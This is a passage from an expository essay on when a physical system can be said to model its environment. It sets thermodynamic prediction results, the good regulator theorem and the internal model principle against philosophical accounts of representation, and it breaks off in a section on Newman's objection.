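# Correlation and representation: when does a physical system model its environment?

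## What does it mean to say that a physical system models its surroundings?

In the loosest sense, a physical system models its surroundings when something inside it varies with something outside it. Stricter senses also require the system to copy the structure of what is outside, to have states that are about the outside world and can be wrong about it, or to act on such states. Philosophers have argued over these senses for decades, usually thinking of people and animals. Over the same period, physicists, control theorists and theoretical biologists published results that seem to prove that far simpler things model their environments too.

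*The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) holds that one can interpret a system responding to a randomly varying signal as computing "an implicit model of the environmental variables". *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) concludes that a living brain, so far as it succeeds as an efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) starts from the free-energy principle, a mathematical account of how things that persist stay distinct from their surroundings, and infers that over time "an organism will become a model of its environment". *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) extends the thermodynamic claim to single molecular machines, arguing that a machine that runs efficiently must at least implicitly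 construct a model of the dynamics around it.

Researchers use "model" in different senses. For Still and colleagues, a system models its surroundings when its present state correlates with signals it has yet to receive. For Conant and Ashby, a regulator models the system it regulates when there is a mathematical mapping from events in that system to events in the regulator. Kirchhoff and colleagues warn against confusing an organism that *is* a model of its niche with one that represents its niche. In their usage, a fish's physiology models the fluid dynamics of the water it swims in, but they don't claim that the fish contains a map of the water.

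### Four claims that share a word

Someone who writes that a system models its environment may be making any of these claims:

1. The system's state correlates with the state of the environment.
2. The system's states mirror the environment's states, so that differences and changes outside line up with differences and changes inside.
3. The system has states with content. Each such state presents the world as being some way, and is wrong if the world is not that way.
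4. The system uses states with content to guide what it does.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it. The claim of correlation holds for tree rings. Every spring the cells under a tree's bark begin to divide, and the year's growth leaves a ring; in a tree sensitive to moisture, a rainier year adds more cells, as the University of Arizona's *The rings inside trees are beginning to tell a different story* (2024) explains. So the width of a ring correlates with that year's rain, and measuring it lets us make a better guess at that year's weather. It is easy to start using the word "represent" here. Rabern (2017), in *Tree-ring semantics*, remarks that growth rings carry information and in the next sentence uses "represent" for the relation between the number of rings and the tree's age.

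A tree's rings mirror the weather of past years as well as correlating with it. They lie in the order in which the years passed, so a wide ring next to a narrow one matches a wet year next to a dry one. A puddle on the pavement correlates with rain during the night, but no arrangement of its parts matches the course of the storm. Control theorists define this kind of matching exactly. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* examines a definition in which a function must take each state of the environment to a different state of the controller, and the controller's next state must follow from its present state by a fixed rule. Conant and Ashby consider progressively looser matches, starting with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral at about one-hundredth scale, then a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, a Mercator projection, and a subway map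 on which only the connections are right. They find no "natural boundary dividing model from non-model" along the way.

A thermometer's reading has content, so it can be wrong, as when it shows 20 degrees in a room at 15. Tree rings can't be wrong in this way, even when their number doesn't match the tree's age. Some trees lay down no ring in a very harsh year, and others lay down two in one year. Dendrochronologists call the extra one a "false ring", but the person who counts it as a year makes the mistake. The thermometer's reading can be correct or incorrect because a manufacturer printed a scale and people take the reading as a measure of the room. A map also gets its content from people. Thermometers and maps are therefore poor guides to how a brain or a cell could have content, since people haven't given those a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories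 of Mental Content* (2004) makes the general point that explaining content by functions is circular if the functions themselves depend on somebody's intentions.

The fourth claim, that a system uses its model, requires something that acts. A thermometer on a wall does nothing with its reading, but a walker whose map puts the bridge in the wrong place ends up on the wrong bank. The walker with the map meets the fourth claim, and the map alone does not. Showing use, unlike showing correlation, takes an experiment. Holding a match under the metal strip of a thermostat cuts out the heating in a cold room, which shows that the heating follows the strip. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a similar case in neuroscience. Many parts of a monkey's nervous system may carry information about which way a field of dots is drifting, but interfering with one area, MT, changes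 the monkey's judgement of the direction. They ask for the same kind of evidence about large language models, where a state that correlates with a concept might have no effect on the output.

The four claims are ordered by how much they assert, but a later claim can be true of a system when an earlier one is false. A thermometer whose needle has jammed at 20 no longer correlates with anything, yet it still reads 20 and is still wrong in a cold room. The thermostat exploits a correlation, though philosophers disagree about whether its strip has any content. Baker and colleagues sort the uses of "representation" across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into states that carry information, states that a system could use, and states that it does use. They also deny that the later senses always include the earlier ones.

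Authors can move from describing a correlation to describing a model or representation without any new evidence. *Energy dissipation and information flow in coupled Markovian systems* (Quenneville and Sivak, 2018) opens with a system whose state correlates with present and future states of its environment, and in the next sentence describes such a system as one that "can be seen as implicitly implementing a predictive model". *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) starts from the inequality that Still and colleagues derived and arrives at a "predictive representation of environmental dynamics". The mathematics is the same in each case, and it concerns correlation.

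### How much a correlation is worth

Mutual information is a standard measure of correlation in this loose sense. It is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Entropy measures this uncertainty. For a variable whose possible values have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is one bit for a fair coin flip and zero for an outcome that is certain.

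Take a weathervane in a place where only two winds blow, north and south, each half the time. Before anyone looks at the vane, the uncertainty about the wind is one bit. The vane sticks a little and points the wrong way 10 per cent of the time, whichever wind is blowing. Someone who sees it pointing north should therefore put the chance of a north wind at 0.9 and of a south wind at 0.1. The uncertainty that remains is

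H(wind | vane) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits,

and the mutual information is what the look at the vane removed:

I(wind; vane) = H(wind) − H(wind | vane) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

A vane that is right nine times in ten gives only about half of the information there is to have about the wind's direction, because a coin toss would be right five times in ten and give none. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, divide the mutual information by the entropy of the feature in question and call the result sensitivity, which for this vane is 0.53 out of a possible 1.

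Mutual information has two properties that matter for the argument about models. First, it is symmetric. The vane carries 0.53 bits about the wind, and the wind carries 0.53 bits about the vane, although nobody supposes that the wind represents the vane. Second, it depends on how reliably vane positions and wind directions go together, not on which position goes with which direction. If a builder mounts the vane backwards, so that it points the wrong way 90 per cent of the time, the calculation still gives 0.53 bits. A person who knows about the mounting can guess the wind as well as before, while a person who does not know will be wrong nine times in ten. Baker and colleagues make the same observation about people wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eye. The wearers reach left for objects on their right, and the natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents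 where things are. But their visual states depend on the scene as strongly as anyone else's, so mutual information does not reflect the error.

Any two variables that are not independent share some mutual information, even if the dependence is weak. Baker and colleagues point out that if sharing information were enough for representation, heart rate would represent excitement and green leaves would represent past sunlight.

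### What makes a state a representation, and of what?

A representation is a state that is about something and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions for a theory of representation to answer. The status question is what makes a state a representation at all, given that most states of most things have no content. The content question is why a state that has content has that particular content. According to the Encyclopedia, philosophers have worked more on the content question. For the theorems about efficient machines and good regulators, however, the status question comes first.

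Establishing that a physical state represents something need not establish what it represents. Experimenters have known for decades that a frog's optic tectum, a visual area of its brain, responds to moving dark spots and controls the snap at prey. Many researchers accept that this activity is a representation but disagree about whether it represents a fly, something to eat, or just a moving dark thing. Correlation cannot settle the dispute, because in an ordinary pond all of these occur together. Pohl and colleagues show how the same problem arises in the laboratory. Suppose an experimenter looks for brain activity that represents the ripeness of an apple and uses a variety that is red when ripe and green when unripe. Activity that tracks only colour will look like a representation of ripeness. A variety that can be ripe while still green would separate the two, but only an experimenter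 who had thought of colour would know to test one.

Philosophers widely treat the possibility of error as the mark of representation because of what it is for a state to have content. According to the essay *Teleosemantics*, any representation divides the ways the world could be into those that would make it true and those that would not. A state that nothing could make false would fit whatever happened, and so would not present the world as being any particular way. The Encyclopedia's example is the belief that today is sunny. A belief has that content only if it is true on sunny days and false on others.

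Error also helps explain behavior. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a piece of rope, mentally represents it as a snake, and jumps back. There is no snake to explain the jump, and the rope explains it only together with the fact that some state in the person's head represented the rope as a snake. A theory based only on correlation has trouble accounting for this, because the state correlates with both snakes and some ropes, and nothing in the correlation marks the ropes as mistakes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the same requirement to neural networks, where a theory must explain how a representation can have a determinate content even though some of its causes are errors.

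A state can meet the requirement without ever having been wrong, because it only has to be capable of error. The error need not be falsehood, since a desire can go unsatisfied and an instruction to a muscle can go badly. The belief that two and two make four cannot be false, so the Encyclopedia is right to apply the requirement only to most kinds of representation. These exceptions hardly matter for the simple systems in the physics and control literature, since the case for saying that a molecular motor represents its environment does not rest on comparing it to arithmetic.

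### When a definition lets in too much

If a representation is any state that carries information about something else, then the heart, the leaves and the puddle all count as representations, and the wind counts as a representation of the vane. This objection is a triviality argument: it shows that a definition covers many cases it plainly should not, along with the ones it should. Thobani lists the possible replies. Whoever offered the definition can replace it with a stricter one, give up the concept, or accept that the concept applies far more widely than anyone thought.

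Some researchers accept very broad definitions. Baker and colleagues report that in machine learning any non-constant function of the data commonly counts as a representation of it. This does little harm to an engineer who only wants to know which functions are useful. Still and colleagues also seem comfortable with a broad definition; their introduction begins "All systems perform computations by means of responding to their environment." Conant and Ashby had already warned that "model" has so many definitions that an author could assert almost anything, even the title of Conant and Ashby's own paper, and make it true by adjusting the definitions. They still believed that the definition they chose was worth a theorem.

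A triviality argument does not refute the theorem. A proof that every efficient system has a model, in a sense of "model" that also fits puddles, can still be sound, but it does not show that those systems have maps, expectations or beliefs. The triviality argument also depends on a shared judgement about which cases plainly should not count, and someone with a looser concept can accept those cases as models. Critics do better when they add what the concept was for. Thobani's example is the suspension spring of a bicycle, whose length varies with the height of the ground under the wheel. People wanted internal models in order to explain how an agent can anticipate what it has not yet met. The spring's length does correlate with the ground just ahead, since ground seldom changes all at once, but nobody can run the spring on its own to simulate the road to come, because it changes only as the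 ground under the wheel pushes on it.

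## Do thermodynamic results prove more than correlation?

The bicycle spring resembles the systems that Still and colleagues study. A randomly varying external force pushes on the system, and the system's state comes to correlate with the present push and with later ones. Their theorem links the part of this correlation that doesn't help with prediction to energy the system must dissipate. The theorem does not settle whether the correlation makes the system a model of its environment.

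### The price of useless memory

The system sits in a heat bath, meaning surroundings at a constant temperature that keep exchanging small amounts of energy with it. Write x_t for the value of the signal at step t and s_t for the state of the system. In each step, the signal first changes from x_t to x_{t+1} while the system stays in state s_t. This does work on the system, as raising a floor does work on a box standing on it. The system then moves to a new state s_{t+1} and exchanges heat with the bath. The probability of each new state depends only on s_t and x_{t+1}.

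Still and colleagues define a system's *memory* as I[s_t, x_t], the mutual information between its state and the signal value it has just responded to. Its *predictive power* is I[s_t, x_{t+1}], the mutual information between the same state and the next signal value. They call memory minus predictive power "nostalgia", and they show that it equals the average work wasted while the signal changes, in units of kT. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, and kT is the typical scale of energy in random molecular motion.

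The proof is short. Wasted work is the work done on the system minus whatever the system stores as free energy, the energy that an ideal process could get back out. The average free energy is the average energy minus kT times the entropy H[s | x], the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the signal. While the signal changes and the system stands still, the work done is exactly the rise in average energy. The energy terms therefore cancel, and only the entropies remain:

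W_wasted = kT (H[s_t | x_{t+1}] − H[s_t | x_t]) = kT (I[s_t, x_t] − I[s_t, x_{t+1}]).

(The entropies here use natural logarithms, so one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69.) The state fitted the old signal better than it fits the new one, and this loss of fit reduces the work that can be recovered.

The signal can be any random process, but the system has to start in equilibrium with the bath and must not affect the signal. The equality covers only the half of the step in which the signal changes. The system wastes more energy as it settles, so the total nostalgia over a whole run is a lower bound on the energy wasted.

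### A particle in two wells

Suppose the signal has two values, left and right, and flips with probability 0.1 at each step. The system is a particle that can sit in a left or a right well, and the signal sets which well is lower. Quenneville and Sivak analyse a system of this kind. If the upper well lies 2.2 kT above the lower one and the particle settles fully at every step, it ends up in the well that matches the signal 90 per cent of the time.

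The memory is 0.53 bits, calculated as for the sticky weathervane. The particle's position matches the *next* value of the signal if the particle copied correctly and the signal stays the same, or if it copied wrongly and the signal flips. The probability of a match is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The predictive power is one bit minus the entropy of an 82–18 split, or 0.32 bits. The remaining 0.21 bits don't help predict the signal and account for about 0.15 kT of dissipation per step.

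The total waste is a little higher. Each flip of the signal lifts most particles from the lower well to the upper and does 1.76 kT of work on average. The signal flips once in ten steps, so the average work is about 0.18 kT per step, of which 0.03 kT is wasted while the particle settles.

The same calculation works for particles that copy the signal more or less accurately:

| Copying error | Memory (bits) | Predictive power (bits) | Useless memory (bits) | Cost as the signal changes (kT per step) |
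|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 (ignores the signal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The particle that copies the signal best has the most predictive power and also wastes the most. With this signal, any state that carries information about the present value carries less about the next one, so a particle can have zero nostalgia only if it has no memory.

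### Why call it a model?

According to Still and colleagues, the system's dynamics compute an implicit model that contains the conditional distribution p(x_{t+1} | s_t). If the particle is on the left, for example, the next signal is left with probability 0.82 and right with probability 0.18. But any two variables with a joint distribution also have a conditional distribution. Given the state of a puddle on the pavement, there is a conditional distribution over the state of the gutters. If having a conditional distribution is enough for a model, the theorem is only about correlation.

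It is also odd to locate this model in the particle, because the figure of 0.82 depends partly on how often the signal flips, a property of the signal. If the signal began to flip half the time, p(x_{t+1} | s_t) would become 50–50 at once, though nothing in the particle had changed. A human forecaster whose climate shifted would keep giving the old odds for a while and would be wrong. The implicit model can't be wrong in this way, because by definition it is whatever the true odds are. It can be wasteful, as measured by nostalgia, but that isn't the kind of error that would show it to be a representation.

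A system can also carry predictive information that nothing uses. Take the same particle and a signal that switches sides at every step. Because the next value is always the opposite of the present one, the particle's position carries as much information about the next value as about the present one. Memory and predictive power are both 0.53 bits, and the nostalgia is zero. Yet each switch still does 1.76 kT of work on the particle, all of which is dissipated as the particle settles. That is ten times the dissipation under the randomly flipping signal.

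*Mutual-Information-Dependent Nonlinear Threshold Response Model Linked to the Free Energy Principle* (Tsuruyama, 2026) separates information from its use more directly. It simulates an organism that estimates a hidden two-valued state from noisy observations. As the observations improved, the accuracy of the estimates rose from 61 to 95 per cent, and the organism's response, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.19 to 0.70. The response rose because Tsuruyama had included a term that made it depend on the mutual information. With that term set to zero, the estimates were just as accurate, but the response stayed at its baseline of 0.15. This proves nothing about real organisms, but it shows that in such a model the use of information has to be added separately.

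A particle that ignores the signal has no nostalgia, so efficiency alone doesn't require a system to correlate with anything. Still and colleagues answer that many biological functions require some correspondence between a system and its environment, so the system's memory can't be zero. That is plausible, but it means the argument starts from a system that already correlates with its surroundings and shows which kind of correlation dissipates the least energy.

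### What survives the charge

Still and colleagues carefully describe the model as implicit and a matter of interpretation. Physicists may use "model" as a technical term, and a reader who keeps the paper's definition in mind will not be misled. But Still and colleagues are less careful elsewhere in the paper, where they write that a system with memory must "conduct predictive inference, at least implicitly" to approach the highest efficiency. Inference normally means drawing a conclusion from evidence, and the mathematics contains no such step.

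The constraint is real, whatever one calls it. Suppose a second signal flips half the time, so its present value doesn't help predict its next. A particle that copies it with error 0.1 also has 0.53 bits of memory, but all of it is useless. The particle must dissipate 0.37 kT per step, against 0.15 kT for copying the steadier signal. An engineer who needs a machine with a given amount of memory should therefore have it track a signal that changes rarely. The result also tightens Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat that erasing information must release. For a device that keeps a memory of its input, that minimum rises by the total nostalgia.

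How much this matters in practice depends on the machine. The machine loses the 0.15 kT at every step, but that is less than one per cent of the roughly 20 kT released by splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel. Quenneville and Sivak calculated what share of all the waste comes from nostalgia. For a weakly driven system, the share is 1/(1 + r), where r is the speed at which the environment changes divided by the speed at which the system responds. If the environment changes nine times as fast as the system responds, nostalgia accounts for a tenth of the waste, and better prediction would save little. Strong driving raises the share.

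When a system is in a steady state, nostalgia also equals what other physicists call the learning rate, the information that the system gains about the signal each time it settles. In the example, the particle loses 0.21 bits whenever the signal moves and recovers 0.21 bits afterwards. Brittain, Jones and Ouldridge (2017), in *What we learn from the learning rate*, found the physical meaning of this quantity unclear and gave an example in which tuning a sensor to maximise it produced an apparently worse sensor. So the same number can be described as waste or as learning, and both descriptions fit the equations equally well.

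A stricter definition of "model" leads to the same bound. Garner (2021), in *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models*, defines a *forecaster* as a device that reads a signal without altering it and whose memory could at any time start up a generator producing sequences with the right statistics. This is much closer to what people want from a model, because the generator runs on without the signal. But Garner assumes a forecaster and derives what it must waste, which doesn't show that an efficient system has to be a forecaster. For the randomly flipping signal, the perfect copier is a forecaster, because the last value is enough to generate continuations with the right statistics, but the sloppier copiers, which waste less, are not.

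### Systems that act on their surroundings

The assumption that the system has no effect on the signal is harmless for a particle in a driven well, but organisms constantly change what they will sense next. In *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) studied the link between efficiency and prediction when a system can affect its own inputs. Their agent receives a symbol and turns it into an output, which it passes to an environment that supplies the next symbol. It gains work by taking in predictable symbols and putting out random ones. If the environment ignores the outputs, the most efficient agent predicts its inputs as well as its memory allows and keeps no record of its outputs.

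When the environment responds to the outputs, these two policies can conflict. In one of their cases, an output of 0 is always followed by an input of 0, and an output of 1 is followed by 0 or 1 with equal probability. To predict the next input, the agent has to remember its last output. But an output it remembers is not random relative to its memory, so it yields no work. The most efficient agent has no memory and outputs 0 about 71 per cent of the time. It gains roughly 0.19 kT of work per round, while a fully predictive agent gains none.

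Fiderer and colleagues measure the work extracted from symbols, which differs from the waste in a driven system, so the 2012 equality still holds. Their results do contradict the general claim that efficient systems must predict. In a second family of environments, they varied how strongly the outputs influenced the inputs. Predictive agents did as well as the best agents when the outputs had no influence or total influence, and worse at every level in between.

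### Could physics supply the selection?

Still and colleagues treat the system's dynamics as fixed, but near the end they ask how such dynamics might have come about. They point out that a more efficient molecular motor can haul a larger cargo, and that efficiency gives reproducing organisms a competitive advantage. Such selection could provide something stronger than correlation. If a lineage kept a mechanism because its states tracked some feature of the world, then tracking that feature might be the mechanism's function, and a mechanism can fail at its function. The theorem doesn't include this step. It describes what an efficient system would be like, but leaves open whether anything pushes systems towards efficiency.

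In *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation*, Kai Ueltzhöffer tries to find that push in physics itself. He starts from dissipative adaptation, the idea that, other things being equal, driven matter is more likely to end up in arrangements whose history reliably dissipated more work. Flames and hurricanes persist because they open a channel for energy that would otherwise stay trapped. Ueltzhöffer argues that this can favour efficient structures, though it seems to favour wasteful ones, because a structure has to draw the work that maintains it from the flow it opens. Where the flow provides barely enough, only an efficient structure lasts, and even that one increases total dissipation compared with no structure at all. Structures that feed on other structures have smaller and smaller differences to draw work from, so the pressure towards efficiency should grow at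 each level, and by the 2012 result efficient structures should be predictive. The argument is heuristic, and the paper leaves the simulations that would test it to future work.

Ueltzhöffer, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks*, simulated a chemical network with three possible self-maintaining states, which all needed the same amount of work but harvested it with different efficiencies. As they lowered the concentration difference that drove the network, the least efficient state collapsed first and the most efficient last. So a shrinking energy supply can select for efficiency, even though all three states were very inefficient in absolute terms. But the driving concentrations were constant within each run, so there was nothing to predict, and the experiment has no bearing on whether prediction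 would emerge. The researchers also lowered the supply by hand, and they concede that food webs go against their picture of a supply that shrinks at each level, because plants and then herbivores concentrate energy for whatever eats them.

### How later work uses the result

Some recent papers cite the theorem for more than it shows. *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption* (2026) says in passing that minimising dissipation "corresponds to the maximisation of predictive power". But in the table above, predictive power and waste rise together. Still and colleagues recommended maximising predictive power *at a given level of memory*, and without that condition the claim is false. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) stays closer to the original. It cites the result to support measuring a learner by how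 much structure it acquires per joule, arguing that this rewards keeping what is predictive and discarding noise.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, reads the theorem more narrowly, as a reason not to count useless memory, and denies that it can "by itself derive intelligent control". Even predictive memory may be useless, since a state that tracks a slow, irrelevant feature of its surroundings has very little nostalgia. In Djordjevic's toy example, one bit determines which action keeps an agent alive and another bit makes no difference. An agent that stores only the irrelevant bit holds as much information as one that stores the vital bit, and by his estimate dissipates as much energy in learning it. He therefore proposes counting only information about what matters to the system's survival or goals, and accepts that physics alone does not determine what that is.

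## Must a good controller contain a model of what it controls?

Still and colleagues started from systems that already correlate with their surroundings. Conant and Ashby made the bolder claim that anything that regulates a system well must contain a model of it, but they proved something much weaker. They thought their theorem gave brain science a theoretical foundation, since a brain regulates its owner's dealings with the world. Researchers still cite it this way. Thobani's examples include a 2013 psychology paper which infers that the brain must build a model to form expectations and simulate possible futures, and a 2020 paper of advice to new robotics students. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that regulators need not be conscious, but it accepts without reservation that they need internal models.

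### The good regulator theorem

The theorem concerns a system in state S, a regulator that takes action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. Conant and Ashby mention several tests of success, such as keeping the outcome within a set of good ones, but for the proof they call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as small as possible. They like this test because it works even when outcomes have no numerical scale, such as the species of fish caught in a trawl. But it measures only how consistent the outcome is, so a heating system that holds a house at 5 degrees all winter passes.

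The theorem is that the simplest of the regulators that minimise H(Z) is a deterministic function of S, so it always responds to a given state of the system in the same way.

Suppose half the nights at a greenhouse are cold and half are mild. If the heater runs on every cold night and no mild one, the greenhouse is always warm and H(Z) is zero. If the heater fails to start on one cold night in ten, frost occurs on 5 per cent of all nights and H(Z) rises to 0.29 bits. The proof generalises this example. If the regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another in the same state of the system, moving probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one makes the distribution more uneven, which lowers its entropy. So an optimal regulator produces only one outcome for each state of the system.

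An optimal regulator can still respond to the same weather in different ways. If the greenhouse has an electric heater and an equally good gas heater, the regulator could toss a coin between them on cold nights. Always using the same one would leave the outcome entropy H(Z) unchanged and make the action depend only on the weather. Conant and Ashby call the coin-tossing regulator unnecessarily complex. Thobani doubts that less randomness always means a simpler design, because a device without noise can be harder to build.

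The title of their paper is therefore wrong even by their own definition of a model, since it refers to *every* good regulator. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) makes this point and proves a version that does cover every good regulator. To do so, it uses a notion of model that depends on how an observer interprets the system and that allows trivial models.

Thobani uses a golf green to show how little "model" means here. The ground slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. This regulator is optimal, and it counts as a model because a constant angle is a deterministic function of the hole's position. But a constant has no entropy, so the angle shares no information with the hole's position and, unlike a tree ring, does not even correlate with what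 it supposedly models.

### Wentworth's repair

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the proof also assumes the regulator can observe the system's state, S. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he points out that people who make a model usually infer hidden facts from evidence, but a regulator that already sees S has nothing to infer. It could copy S to its output and still count as a model of the system.

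He therefore gives the regulator evidence X in place of S. If the evidence settles what state the system is in, the simplest optimal action is still a function of S. If the evidence leaves some doubt, he switches from minimum entropy to maximum expected utility, and the action becomes a function of the posterior P(S | X), the probability of each system state given the evidence. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) relaxes a different assumption and lets the outcome depend partly on chance.)

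But this shows only that the regulator behaves *as if* it had computed the posterior and then used it to select an action. The regulator need not contain the posterior, because a lookup table that maps evidence directly to actions would behave the same way.

Wentworth adds a delay to force the controller to contain a model. For example, a weather observer has a page of readings X in the evening and leaves a note M for a colleague. In the morning the colleague can buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. The price Y can be anything up to £1 and appears only in the morning, when the readings are gone. The colleague should buy if the chance of rain is higher than the price in pounds.

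Suppose the chance of rain is 60 per cent given one page of readings and 70 per cent given another. At a price of 65p the right decisions differ, so the notes must differ too. The same is true of any two pages that give different chances of rain, because some price lies between those chances. If two pages give the same chance, the right decision is the same at every price, so the notes don't need to distinguish them. The shortest note that is always good enough therefore records only the chance of rain.

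Wentworth's theorem has the same structure. The regulator must make the best possible decisions, and it must store what it learns from X until Y arrives, using as little memory as it can. Y must also be able to set a wide enough range of tasks that, for any two different posteriors, the best action differs on at least one task. Then M(X), the stored information, equals M(X′) exactly when P(S | X) = P(S | X′), so the regulator stores the posterior in some encoding.

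This is a respectable sense of "model". The note varies with the evidence, sums up everything the readings reveal about rain, and guides a decision after the readings have gone. Unlike the implicit model of Still and colleagues, it can also be wrong if the climate changes. The theorem no longer applies then, because the pair have stopped making the best decisions, but the mechanism it describes can still be wrong.

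The theorem doesn't specify how the note must represent the probability. The word "blue" could mean 60 per cent and "Tuesday" 70 per cent, provided the colleague knew the code. The note also need not contain anything about how weather develops from one hour to the next. How much detail the model needs depends on the range of tasks. If the price were always 50p, the note would only have to indicate whether rain was more likely than not. An observer with plenty of paper could also leave the readings instead of a probability.

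A commenter on Wentworth's post concluded that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. The theorem makes that more plausible, but it covers systems that make perfect decisions and store as little information as possible, and trained networks are not guaranteed to do either.

### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby distinguished regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance from regulators that sense only its effect. A cow's blood temperature rises without first falling when icy air blows past, because its skin senses the cold and its nervous system reacts before the blood cools. The cow's brain also contains a centre that responds to a drop in blood temperature. Conant and Ashby called this second method, control by error, primitive and inferior, because something has to go wrong before the regulator can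 act.

But a controller that senses only its own errors can eventually eliminate them if the disturbance follows a fixed rule. When a car on cruise control meets a long, even slope, it slows down, and the controller keeps adding throttle while the car is below its set speed. Once the car is back at that speed, the controller stops adding throttle but keeps what it has already added, which is the amount the slope requires.

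Control theorists proved in the 1970s that a good controller must contain something like a model. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, summarises this result, the internal model principle, for linear systems. To cancel a class of disturbances perfectly, and to keep doing so when the properties of the controlled system vary a little, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. For constant disturbances the copy is an integrator, which adds up past errors, and for disturbances that swing back and forth it is an oscillator.

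The arguments about brains and agents need a version that isn't limited to linear systems. Thobani examines the most general one, due to the control theorist W. M. Wonham. It has an *exosystem*, which is the source of disturbances, a *plant*, which is the thing to be controlled, and a controller. On the hill these are the slope, the car and the cruise control. Wonham makes four assumptions:

1. Internal stability: the state of the exosystem determines the states of the controller and the plant.
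2. Detectability: while regulation is perfect, the full sequence of controller states is enough to work out the state in which the exosystem started.
3. Perfect regulation: the system settles, at least in the long run, into a set of good states.
4. Error feedback: while the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.

It follows that the controller contains an "internal model" in Wonham's sense. Its dynamics are autonomous, so it runs by a rule of its own, and the map from environment states to controller states is one-to-one, so different environment states always correspond to different controller states.

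The assumptions already contain most of this conclusion. Autonomy amounts to error feedback, and internal stability provides a map from environment states to controller states. Only the claim that this map is one-to-one needs proof. Suppose two environment states corresponded to the same controller state. Because the controller runs by its own rule, it would then pass through the same sequence of states in both cases, and nobody could tell from that sequence where the environment had started, which contradicts detectability.

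*The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* accepts, in reply to a reader's question, that the theorem more or less assumes its conclusion. It credits Wonham and others with the further claim that real controllers naturally satisfy the assumptions when they do their job. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) shows that, under the same assumptions, one can read the controller's states as beliefs about its environment. However, this reading only has to satisfy a consistency equation, which is not a demanding standard.

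### A spring and a rock

Thobani's bicycle example satisfies the assumptions and the criteria with only a spring. The environment is the ground under the front wheel, described by its height and how much that height is about to change. The plant is the bicycle's frame, and regulation is perfect when the frame stays level. The controller is the suspension spring, described by its length and its change in length. Thobani stipulates that each change in the ground's height is half the previous one, until a change falls below 0.1, after which the ground is flat. If the ground starts at height 0 and first rises by 0.8, it climbs to 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.55 and stays there.

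Each ground height puts a different force on the spring and so gives it a different length. Someone could work out the height and slope at which the ride began from the sequence of lengths. The ground flattens out, so the frame ends up level. The force then stops changing, so no error signal reaches the spring and its length stays the same. The ground follows a rule, and each state of the ground has its own spring state, so the spring's states follow a matching rule. The example meets all four assumptions and both criteria.

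The spring isn't regulating anything, since the frame levels out only because the ground does. It still satisfies the assumptions, which require only that the system reach a good state, whatever brings it there. The golf putter satisfied them for the same reason.

A natural repair is to require that the environment have no effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. This excludes the spring, which matches the ground only because the ground keeps pushing on it. Thobani replies that people who cite the theorem would then have to show that their brain or robot is causally insulated in this way, which they have not tried to do. Complete insulation is also too strict a requirement, since an error signal reaches the controller as soon as something goes wrong, and Thobani thinks weaker insulation might be enough for a model. The more serious problem is that a rock can meet the stronger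 requirement.

Waves reach a beach at regular intervals, alternately high and low. The first wave hits a rock. If the wave is high, it flings the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. Thobani stipulates that later waves do not affect the rock, so it stays where the first wave put it. The rock also contains a clock, perhaps a pattern of radiation, that is in a different state at every tick. The rock's full state at any moment is therefore its clock reading and its location. Thobani sorts these states into two groups, here called A and B, according to whether the wave arriving at that moment is high or low.

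| Clock reading | Rock on the beach (first wave high) | Rock on the seabed (first wave low) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | high wave: A | low wave: B |
| 1 | low wave: B | high wave: A |
| 2 | high wave: A | low wave: B |
| 3 | low wave: B | high wave: A |

The rock is in group A exactly when the wave is high and in group B exactly when the wave is low, so the map from waves to groups is one-to-one. The groups also follow their own rule, A then B then A. The rock therefore contains an internal model of the waves by Wonham's criteria, even though no wave affects it after the first tick. The same method works for any environment that follows a fixed rule. The location records how the environment started and the clock records how long ago that was, which together determine what the environment is doing now. Thobani took the clock from a 1996 paper in which the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether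 a rock implements every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised the problem with matching structures in 1928, when he objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know the structure of the physical world but not the nature of the things that have it. He argued that knowing the structure alone would tell us almost nothing except how many things there are.

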